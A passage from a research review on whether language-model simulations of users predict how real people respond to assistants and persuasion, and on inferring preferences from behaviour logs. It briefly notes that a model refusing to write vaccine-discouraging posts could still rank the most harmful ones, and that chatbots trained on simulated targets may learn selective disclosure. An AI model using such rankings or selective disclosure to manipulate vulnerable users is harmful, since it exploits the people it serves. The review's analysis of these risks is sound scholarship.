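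The people who made those choices had never received the false order, so ignoring it was the best way to predict what they chose. Centaur also predicted better with the original text intact, so it uses some of the context. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the wider research programme was "not refuted", but that the burden of proof had shifted. The objection is more serious for simulated users than for Centaur's original tests, because changing an assistant changes the text the user reads, and a simulator that relies mainly on the user's earlier behaviour may react too little.

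In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. This objection matters for psychology, but a company could still use a simulator that explained nothing about the mind if it reacted to new assistants as people do.

### Resembling people and predicting their reactions

Suppose 60% of people accept an old assistant's suggestions and 40% accept a new one's. One simulator predicts 80% for the old assistant and 60% for the new one, while another predicts 60% for both. The second would do better in a comparison with the old assistant's log, which it matches perfectly, but only the first predicts the 20-percentage-point fall in acceptance.

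Realism can still be valuable when a company needs the level itself. In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) fine-tuned a simulator on messages from a research collection of search conversations. Fine-tuning made its messages indistinguishable from the originals to a classifier, which no set of instructions had done. Three human judges identified the real user in only 4 to 11 of 30 trials, when guessing would give about 15. They mistook the simulated user for the real one more often than chance, which suggests that the two still differed in some way.

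In one set of held-out conversations, the real messages retrieved nothing relevant 86% of the time. On those same turns, messages from a simulator with ordinary instructions retrieved something relevant 57% of the time, and those from the fine-tuned simulator did so 14% of the time. The fine-tuned simulator therefore gave a much better estimate of how often the search engine would fail people. But it did not improve the ranking of different search systems, which depended on how well a language model judged the results' relevance. Removing the simulated person's background did not spoil that ranking.

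To test whether a simulator can predict reactions to a change, researchers need data on how real people reacted to one. In *SimGym*, Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026) used data from 20 online shops that had switched to a new design on Shopify, an e-commerce platform. They built simulated shoppers from records of each shop's visitors and had them browse both designs. They report state-of-the-art agreement between the simulated and real changes in how often shoppers added items to their carts. However, two runs with identical settings and 700 simulated shoppers gave the same direction of change in only about 73% of shops, and the sizes of the changes in the two runs had a correlation of about 0.65.

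Where the two runs disagreed about the direction, one must have been wrong, so on average a single run could be right in at most about 87% of shops. Castelo and colleagues also selected shops where the design had made a measurable difference, so their test does not measure how often the simulation would predict an effect when there was none. For the real results, they compared periods before and after the switch, though they excluded shops where promotions, prices or seasons might explain the difference.

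Simulators can also predict the direction of an effect correctly but get its size badly wrong. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) compared a language model's responses with results from an archive of experiments by Upworthy, a media site. The uncorrected responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Suppose the earlier guilt message actually raised the share of lonely customers who stay from 10% to 60%. A simulator that shrank the effect by the same proportion would predict a rise from 10% to about 30%.

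## Do simulated people respond to persuasion as real people do?

A company can fit simulated customers to its logs or prompt a language model to play them, perhaps by giving it an age, an occupation and some opinions. A prompted model relies on its original training and has learned nothing from the logs.

Almost every study that compares simulated with real persuasion tests language models that are only prompted, not fitted to interaction logs. A fitted simulator might succeed even if prompted models fail. But the results still matter for tactics that are missing from the log, because for those tactics a fitted simulator built on a language model has little to draw on except the model's original training.

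### Predicting which messages work

*Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of prompted models. It covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated respondents who had seen different experimental materials, and the difference between their answers was the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation alone does not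 explain the accuracy.

The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. An error of constant proportion would do little harm, because it wouldn't change the ranking of messages and a company could halve every prediction. But the language model in Persson's Upworthy study underestimated effects, so a company would need some human results to know whether to scale its predictions up or down.

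The correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions side by side, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. A company choosing among a dozen messages is in a situation more like a megastudy's. Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, also note that the earlier version found low correlations for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups. *The AI interviewer* cites a similar result from Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor. Such a model could predict that a message works on average but fail to identify the group most vulnerable to it.

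In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a language model to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from economics. It was right 78% of the time, but did worse on experiments that involved ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

### Changing one person's mind

Predicting a message's average effect on thousands of people is easier than predicting whether it will persuade one of them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tried the harder task with data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a delta symbol to replies that change their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. They then prompted eight language models to play the poster and judge each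 reply separately.

The models' agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half of the replies had succeeded, κ here equals 1 minus twice the error rate. The models were therefore wrong between 41% and 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Other people might also struggle to guess what would persuade a stranger whose background they don't know, so the low scores alone reveal little about how models differ from people. The pattern of the models' errors is more informative. Purely emotional replies persuaded 41.67% of the human posters, but the models accepted only 24.34% of these replies on average. The human figure is imprecise because there were only about 60 such replies. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility, such as professional experience. They also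 favoured replies that closely matched the original post's wording, while people were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in something new.

The prompt also made a large difference. In reality, 50% of the replies persuaded the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the same replies when it played the poster, but when the researchers asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, its predicted success rate was about 20%.

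In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave their models much more information about each person. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and then rated their agreement again. Six prompted models predicted each person's second rating from the comments, the first rating, the person's familiarity with the topic, and demographic and personality data.

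When given the real starting views, all of the six models except Llama-3.3-70B showed no significant bias in either direction. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in this test. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference from the participants, about 0.01 points, yet its individual predictions were off by an average of 0.82 points, the second-worst result. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by an average of 0.64 points.

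In all six models, simulated people changed their views more often than real people did, but by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing were unrelated to the participants' rankings (correlations between −0.04 and 0.02). When the models had to predict the starting views from the other data, all six got both the starting and final views wrong. Much of their apparent success therefore came from being given each person's starting view, which many people never changed. Removing the demographic and personality data made no consistent difference.

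A simulation that runs for several rounds may lose this advantage, because each round after the first starts from views the model itself produced. Pohl and colleagues call this risk simulation drift, though they tested only a single round.

### Refusing and arguing back

Participants in these studies had little at stake, whereas a customer can lose money or walk away. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between a sales chatbot and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents seeking partners for their adult children, and 793 of them went on to pay. At up to three points in each of 374 conversations, Chen gave a Claude model the parent's profile and the conversation so far, and prompted it to write the parent's next message. A language model then sorted the real and simulated messages into stages such as resisting, considering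 and deciding.

| | Real parents | Simulated parents |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting, among those who never paid | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering, among those who never paid | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Resisting, among those who later paid | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering, among those who later paid | 33.7% | 46.6% |
| Considering, after a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Considering, after a sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% |

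In one conversation, a real parent said they were busy, while the simulated parent asked about the price. Liang Chen concludes that simulators fail mainly with customers who eventually walk away.

Even an accurate simulator can seem too interested when compared with people who don't buy, and too resistant when compared with people who do. Suppose that half of the parents who reach a certain point in a conversation say they are busy and never pay, while the other half ask the price and later pay. A perfect simulator has no way to predict which parents will pay, so it would give each reply half the time. On average, its replies would be too interested for the parents who never paid and too resistant for those who did. Liang Chen found a similar pattern after telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. On average, it was 0.10 of a stage too interested for non-buyers and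 0.19 too resistant for buyers, and it was close to correct overall. Chen interprets this as an error that moved from one group to the other, but an accurate simulator would produce the same pattern.

The comparisons that ignore what parents did later are stronger evidence. Without the extra instruction, the simulated parents were too interested overall, especially after a sales pitch. Buyers made up about half of the sample but only 28% of all conversations, so simulated parents that matched the whole customer base should, if anything, have seemed less interested than the parents in the sample. A chatbot trained on these simulated parents would overestimate how well sales pitches work.

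Simulated users can also argue back at the wrong times. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had expressed. Prompted language models wrote the user's next message, and another model judged whether each message disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's position.

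| | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (smaller sample) | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Of the three models in the table, Luna pushed back at the overall rate closest to real users', but it did so equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed. Sol and Opus pushed back far too often, but their responses to disagreement were much more like real users'. Part of Luna's shortfall of 12 percentage points comes from how pushback is defined. Luna often answered a challenge by saying that the assistant had misunderstood, and about half of those replies were a way of insisting. Counting that half as pushback would reduce the shortfall to about 5 points.

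Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. It disputed 21% of the assistant's challenges that a related OpenAI model judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect, while real users disputed 19% and 24%. Luna also disagreed when the assistant endorsed mistaken opinions that Luna was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna explained what was wrong with it. The contrast is less clear on a smaller set of challenges labelled by Claude, where Luna disputed 25% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones, and real users disputed 14% and 27%.

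Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations did not make it respond to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge that the user had shown helped, mostly because Luna stopped correcting its own opinions. It still disputed incorrect challenges about as often as before, so a chatbot that persuades people with false claims might look less effective on Luna than it would be with real people.

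### A perfectly rational target

Designers can also program a simulated person to be rational, instead of fitting it to a log or prompting a language model to play someone. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of target of persuasion with real people. They use "planning theory of mind" to mean working out what someone knows and wants, and using that to plan how to change their mind.

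In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four. To win, the persuader must reveal the two that make the persuader's preferred proposal look best and hold back the other two, which would make the target choose a different proposal. In the "revealed" version, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to ask or guess.

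The rational bot answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. It treats every fact it receives as true, and it changes its choice only if those facts make another proposal better by its own fixed values. People played the target in a second experiment, using values the researchers assigned to them, and in a third, using their own values. The persuaders were either people or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

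| Target | Human persuaders, hidden | o3, hidden | Human persuaders, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

The results with human targets are imprecise. The 94% is 17 of 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of games in the third experiment because the target's first choice did not match the values inferred from a survey. But the difference between the bot and people is too large to dismiss. Moore and colleagues also calculated how the bot would have responded to the messages people received. In the hidden version with assigned values, o3's messages persuaded 51% of people but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

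People were easier to persuade than the bot for several reasons, some of them sensible. They volunteered what they cared about, so o3 hardly needed to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, while people may have been willing to go along with the persuader. In the second experiment, judged by the full facts, people's choices were never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and were better in 19% of games. But persuaders also seem to have succeeded by changing how much people cared about different outcomes, which could never work on the bot. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

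Moore and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the bot, but their results suggest that a chatbot trained this way would learn to ask questions and reveal facts selectively. Flattery and clever reframing would neither raise nor lower its reward, provided that it also delivered the right facts. Any rhetorical habits from its original training could therefore survive, and a test on the bot would not show their effect on people. A company that relied on the bot could also misjudge which of two persuaders is more effective. In the hidden version, human persuaders did far better than o3 when the target was the bot, but o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders when the target was a person.

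### Why realistic answers can give wrong effects

Companies often have no experiment to check a predicted effect against, so they check whether the simulated answers look like real ones. As the earlier example of an old and a new assistant showed, a simulator can match people's answers in one condition and still get the effect wrong. A close match in both conditions may not be enough either, because errors in opposite directions add up. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 60% to 62%. A simulator that is accurate to within 2 points in both conditions could predict anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 6.

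Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate interventions or none. The interventions included describing the scientific consensus and asking people to write a letter to future generations. Three small prompted models predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and effort in a task that led to real tree planting, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

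The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, almost as accurate as simple regressions fitted to the human data, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the two kinds of error were only weakly correlated (0.10).

A prompt that helps a model predict individual answers can make it worse at predicting the effects of persuasion. When Li and Ji added the answers of six similar participants to the prompt, all three models predicted individual answers better, but the error in their predicted effects rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of tree planting, the error rose from 8 points to 44. Another prompt, which had the models first reason about a person's values and beliefs, reduced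 the error in eight of nine combinations. A company that chose prompts by how well they predicted individual answers would probably have rejected this second prompt.

Actions were harder to predict than attitudes. When the researchers rewrote interventions to argue the opposite case, the predicted attitudes generally shifted in the right direction, but the predicted actions followed no consistent pattern. GPT-4o-mini also overstated how closely people's actions match their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was a weak 0.11 among real people, but between 0.39 and 0.75 among simulated people, depending on the prompt.

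Li and Ji tested only small models without fine-tuning, and fine-tuned simulators may do better. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. This brought their best model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of human answers in studies that were not in its training data. The result is promising, but it measures realism, which was a poor guide to effects in Li and Ji's tests.

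*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains one way a simulated experiment can go wrong even if every answer is realistic. A prompt such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from the conversation, so two experimental conditions can end up containing different people. If a health coach talks to the man in technical terms, the model may infer that he is a serious athlete. If the coach speaks more generally, the model may infer that he is less active.

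Let a be the coach, X the traits that the prompt leaves out and Y the outcome. A real experiment with random assignment gives the average

Σ E[Y | a, X] P(X),

where the sum runs over the possible traits. The simulation replaces P(X) with P(X | a), so the mix of traits depends on the coach. Suppose that 80% of athletes and 40% of other men are satisfied whichever coach they get, so the coach makes no difference. If the technical coach makes the model play an athlete 75% of the time and the general coach only 25%, the simulated satisfaction rates will be 70% and 50%. The simulation has invented a 20-point effect.

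To detect this, Lin and colleagues asked simulated people about things the experiment could not have changed, such as their race, citizenship and political party. In one test, an assistant praised or criticised a book or film, and the simulated user then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Small differences in the background answers would arise by chance, but for many of the models the answers differed substantially between praise and criticism. Describing the person in more detail beforehand often reduced these differences, especially when the details were closely related to the topic. But in a separate survey test, adding general details such as region, income and education initially made the problem worse for some models.

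The guilt message could cause the same error. Telling a simulated customer that the company will miss her may lead the simulation to portray someone who is already attached to the company. The message would then seem to work partly because the simulation was portraying a different person.

### From familiar persuasion to new tactics

The accurate predictions for unpublished experiments show that a prompted model can generalise to results that were not in its training text. But a new experiment may not test a new form of influence. These experiments mostly used written materials in surveys, and the training text contains many similar arguments and appeals.

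In this sense, the guilt message is a familiar tactic even though it is missing from the company's log, and a prompted model could reasonably help rank several versions of it. This ability can also be misused. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone pick the most harmful ones from a list.

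There is much less evidence about tactics that depend on timing, on what a user confided last month, or on a friendship built over weeks. The ChangeMyView study used single replies, and Pohl and colleagues used three comments per topic. The matchmaking conversations were longer, with a median of 16 turns, but the simulator wrote only the next message in a real conversation, so its mistakes could not accumulate.

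A company can't correct for these errors with a safety margin in one direction, because simulated parents were too receptive to sales pitches, while simulated forum posters responded too little to purely emotional replies. If a new tactic combined a sales pitch with an emotional appeal, a simulator might overestimate or underestimate its effect, and only a trial with people could show which.

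## Which extra assumptions or data narrow the gap?

Designers can narrow the gap by assuming something the log can't show or by collecting a different kind of data. An assumption lets them pick one explanation from the many that fit the log. If the assumption is false, they will usually pick the wrong explanation, which will often fit the log as well as the right one.

### An option of known value

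In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied serial fiction using 15 months of reading and payment records. They used the anchor action described earlier, assuming that giving up on a story is worth zero and ends the reader's choices.

The rewards can then be worked out one episode at a time. Take a reader with β = 1 and δ = 0.9 who reads episode 9 when he reaches it 80% of the time, and episode 10 90% of the time. Since stopping is worth zero, the long-run value of reading episode 9 equals the log-odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Under the logit formula, the value of reaching episode 10 is minus the logarithm of the chance of stopping there, −ln(0.1) = 2.30. The immediate reward from episode 9 is therefore

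1.39 − 0.9 × 2.30 = −0.69.

He apparently finds episode 9 dull and reads it to get to episode 10.

Suppose stopping also lets him sleep. If sleep is worth 1 whenever he stops, the true reward from episode 9 is −0.59, so the anchor causes only a small error. But if sleep is worth nothing at episode 9 and 1 at episode 10, because it is late by then, the true reward is −1.59. In this example, the error is much smaller when the anchor is wrong by the same amount everywhere than when that amount varies by situation.

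Rawat and Rust call anchoring assumptions "far from innocuous", because a wrong one can distort forecasts without worsening the model's fit to the log.

Changes in a service's rules can help test a model's assumptions. Lee, Kumar and Sudhir, in *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, studied a fiction platform that shortened the wait for free episodes by different amounts across 10,000 series. Shorter waits increased reading. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic ones could reduce it because readers no longer needed to pay. A model fitted to data from before the change should predict results like these. If it can't, its anchor is one of the assumptions that may be wrong.

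### The same rewards under different rules

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that researchers can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, by observing them in two sufficiently different environments. In the football clip example, the log-odds of a click were c + f, where c is the clip's immediate reward and f is the reward per period of a football feed. Once clicks stop affecting the feed, the log-odds are just c. If a viewer's click rate then falls from 73% to 62%, the log-odds fall from about 1 to about 0.5, so c and f must both be about 0.5.

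The environments have to differ enough for the change in click rates to be detectable. If clicks still led to a football feed 95% of the time, Ruth, who cares only about the clip, would still click 73.1% of the time, and Sam, who cares only about the feed, would click 72.1% of the time. Measuring a click rate with a standard error of half that one-percentage-point difference would take about 8,000 offers. If clicks stopped affecting the feed altogether, about 20 offers would give a standard error of half the resulting difference between Ruth's and Sam's rates.

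This method can fail if users don't notice the change. Sam would keep clicking 73% of the time, and researchers would conclude that he was just like Ruth. Changes in taste can also mislead them. If Ruth grew tired of football while the service was changing its rules, her click rate might fall to 62% as well, and they would wrongly attribute half of her original interest to the feed. Randomly assigning users to the old or new rules over the same period helps with the second problem, because a general loss of interest in football would affect both groups.

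Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for people with the same rewards but different discount factors. If δ were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the football feed would be worth 4f at the moment of the click, so the log-odds would be c + 4f. To use this result, a company would have to know both discount factors and find people who wanted the same things. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers people who share a reward function but act in different environments, and notes that one ambiguity remains however many of these people researchers observe.

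Researchers who can design the environments in which they observe someone need surprisingly few to narrow down that person's preferences. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for an observer who can watch someone in any environment, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. A streaming service has much less freedom because it can't freely choose what a click leads to.

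### A bias specified in advance

Researchers cannot learn whether people choose well by changing the rules, but they can write a particular bias into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is divided by 1 + kd. Suppose k = 1 and a woman's route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. The doughnut is worth 6 and the café meal 10. Three steps from the shop and four from the café, she values them at 6/4 = 1.5 and 10/5 = 2, so she sets off for the café. At the shop door, one step from the café, she values the doughnut at 6 and the meal at 10/2 = 5, so she buys the doughnut.

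Evans and colleagues gave their model three short walks like this, two of which ended at the doughnut shop. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. The 0.59 is appropriately modest, because three walks are very little evidence. It also depends on how likely the researchers assumed random choice was beforehand, and on their decision to treat the undiscounted value of a meal as the person's real preference.

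Richer data can strengthen the case for a specified bias. In *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2025) studied a drama series of 80 one-minute episodes on an American app. Viewers paid for episodes with tokens, which were cheaper in larger packages, so the package size they chose gave some indication of how much they planned to watch. Those who bought at least one package planned to watch for 28 minutes on average but watched for 51. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, session lengths alone could not distinguish Lena, who enjoyed nearly everything she watched, from Omar, who did not, but purchase records like these might.

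Repeatedly buying small packages may also be sensible for someone who isn't sure the story will stay good. Bao therefore looks at viewers who bought the smallest packages between episodes 40 and 70, when they knew the series well, and finds that they still systematically overspent. But the model assumes that viewers never foresee their own temptation, so it doesn't fit someone who buys small packages to make herself stop and think.

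Bao estimates that temptation adds 18.5 cents to the apparent value of a minute of viewing and lasts 6.6 minutes on average. Removing it would raise the average viewer's benefit from $0.21 to $0.74. The model treats those 18.5 cents as an error, so this estimate relies on a judgement about what is good for viewers as well as on their purchases.

A bias can even make preferences easier to infer. A perfectly rational viewer always plays the quiz show, whether she values it 0.1 or 3 units more than the documentary. If she chooses noisily and we know that β = 1, she plays it 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so we can estimate how much she cares from how often she picks each show. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that noisy choice can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect rationality. They also simulated eight types of irrationality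 in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. Some strength of each bias led to better inferences than rational behaviour did, except for a distorted perception of gains and losses.

These gains require the right model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as noisy, the inferences could be worse than the initial guesses, and in those cases ignoring the behaviour would have been better. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for companies, which are more likely to know that their users are short-sighted than to know by how much.

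### Learning the bias from data

Companies that can't specify people's biases in advance might try to learn them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner that turns wants into actions. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 examples of behaviour with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. In another, they gave it no known rewards but first trained it to imitate a rational planner, which amounts to assuming that people are roughly rational. The table shows the share of the best possible reward that a system could obtain by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over twelve kinds of simulated people moving through grids.

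| How the planner was chosen | Share of best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the earlier impossibility result. Nothing ruled out absurd combinations of wants and errors, and the network learned one. Yet this version best predicted what a perfectly rational person would do after the researchers moved the walls, getting 72.4% of actions right, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a rational planner. A company that chose between the two by testing their predictions, even in new surroundings, would have picked the one with nearly useless rewards.

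Learning the planner also lowered performance. When the simulated people were perfectly rational, an exact planning formula achieved 98.1% of the best possible reward, while the network trained on known rewards achieved 86.9%. Shah and colleagues, who tested only simulated people, conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases until neural planners improve.

Both learned versions also assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different habits in different areas of life. The same concern applies to calibrating β on assigned goals, as Ghosal and colleagues did with their coloured tiles. Someone who is careful when an experimenter tells her what each tile is worth may be careless when she picks a film late at night. Calibration would then overestimate her β, which did more harm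 in their simulations than underestimating it.

### Decisions with no obvious answer

Decisions made under uncertainty can reveal more about preferences than decisions where the right answer is clear. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c measure how bad it is to treat someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c how bad it is to miss someone who is. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If a doctor following this rule starts treating patients at a probability of 20%, then c = 0.2, and she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Cases where the diagnosis is certain reveal nothing about this trade-off, since every doctor would make the same decision.

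The number of decisions needed to estimate c to within ε is proportional to 1/(pε), where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If such cases become ten times rarer, researchers need ten times as many decisions. They can still estimate c from the decisions of a doctor who ignores some of the evidence, provided they know which evidence she uses. Under further conditions, they need only a list of possibilities for which evidence that is.

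The method also assumes that the doctor would rather be right than wrong, which rules out the possibility that she wants to be wrong and makes the opposite errors. It further assumes that she and the researchers agree about the probabilities. If she treats patients with a 10% risk because she thinks their risk is 20%, researchers will infer that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad, when she considers it four times as bad. Chatbot users make comparable decisions, such as whether to check an answer that might be wrong, but a company knows less about how likely users think an error is.

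Beliefs also change with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries several genres before learning that he likes thrillers best. If he chooses according to the logit formula with a known β, and his estimates of what he likes become accurate quickly enough, researchers can estimate his preferences by counting how often he has chosen each option. His early mistakes affect the estimate less as the log grows. For example, if he picks at random for 100 evenings and then chooses thrillers 88% of the time, the overall rate implies log-odds of about 1.68 after 1,000 evenings and about 1.96 after 10,000, close to the true value of 2.

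If he merely does well in the long run, researchers can generally learn only his favourite. The paper's method treats his latest choice as that favourite, and acting on this guess loses little more in total than his own mistakes did.

Both methods assume that he had a fixed preference to discover. If he loved documentaries in January and the recommender gave him a taste for thrillers by June, a model of learning would treat his early choices as mistakes. The company could then wrongly conclude that it had helped him discover what he had always wanted.

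### Response times and survey answers

Services could also record how long people take to choose. Psychologists often model quick decisions as a race in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold a in favour of one option or the other. If the evidence grows on average at a rate equal to the utility gap Δ, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

log-odds = 2aΔ

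average time = (a/Δ) tanh(aΔ).

The threshold a now determines reliability, β = 2a. Maya (β = 1, with a gap of 2) and Tom (β = 4, with a gap of 0.5) played the quiz show equally often, but Maya's average decision time is 0.19 and Tom's is 3.05. Tom takes sixteen times as long because he weighs a small difference carefully. Choices and decision times together identify both β and the gap.

This works only if the recorded time is time spent deciding. If Tom makes tea while the menu is open, his preference will look weaker and his judgement more careful than they are. People may also differ in how quickly they turn the same difference in value into evidence. If so, we can't use the times alone to compare how much Maya and Tom care.

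Surveys can reveal preferences that don't show up in behaviour. Lena and Omar had sessions of the same length, but Omar might well say he wished he had stopped after two videos. Asking users can also help with chatbots, since outside raters in the shopping study could barely tell from the conversations how satisfied the shoppers had been. But survey answers have errors too. Laidlaw and Russell point out that people may judge options differently when reading about them than when experiencing them.

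The timing of a question can also affect the answer. Someone may be enjoying herself in the middle of a three-hour session but feel guilty at the end. If she gives different answers at those two times, the company has to decide which to believe.

### Agreement about what counts as a mistake

That decision requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Such assumptions can come from the judgement of ordinary people. For example, a viewer might become more likely to play a film when it moves to the start of the row, when a friend recommends it, or when the studio makes it funnier. Most of us would call the effect of position a bias and the effect of humour a preference. We might disagree about the friend's recommendation, because watching what friends watch can be part of the pleasure.

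Evans and colleagues tested whether people make such judgements in similar ways. They showed 120 people the walks past the doughnut shop, after two earlier walks that suggested the walker preferred the café. The highest-rated explanations were that she had given in to temptation or, when she took a longer route, that she was avoiding it. This supports using temptation as an explanation in simple, familiar situations where observers know something about the person's past.

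Agreement among judges can rule out the absurd planners and supply labels for training a model to recognise mistakes, but it can't show that the labels are right. If the judges all think romance novels are a waste of time, a recommender trained on their labels will treat every hour spent reading them as a lapse. Agreement is also likely to be weakest for new technology, because few people have a settled view on whether talking to a chatbot every night is a bad habit or a friendship.

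### Trials of persuasion

None of these methods can show how customers would respond to the guilt message, because nobody in the log received it. The company could find out by sending it to randomly chosen people who have agreed to take part in a trial. Suppose it sends the guilt message to 1,000 customers and a reminder to another 1,000, and 20% of the first group and 10% of the second stay. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 13. This estimate doesn't depend on a theory of why the message works, but it applies only to this message, these people and this period.

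A message can have a small average effect and still strongly affect a vulnerable minority. If the message kept 60% of lonely customers and 10% of everyone else, and 5% of customers were lonely, the overall rate would be 12.5%. The expected difference from the reminder would be 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.4, so a trial of this size could easily miss it. A company worried about such a minority has to recruit enough of its members to study them separately.

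These are also the people whom an ethics committee may be most reluctant to include. Consent makes a trial more acceptable, but it affects who takes part. If 60% of customers agree and 20% of those stay after the guilt message, the share among all customers could be anywhere from 12% to 52%, because the trial has no data on the other 40%. Consent can also make people more wary. Researchers could conceal the purpose and explain it afterwards, but that weakens the consent. Refunding participants and letting them cancel would reduce the harm, but researchers then couldn't see whether people would have kept paying for months.

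*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that susceptibility can change quickly. In a randomised trial, some participants took a short interactive tutorial in which they played a language model in training, and others watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, another tried to get money for no particular reason, and the third recommended hotels and labelled some "Featured".

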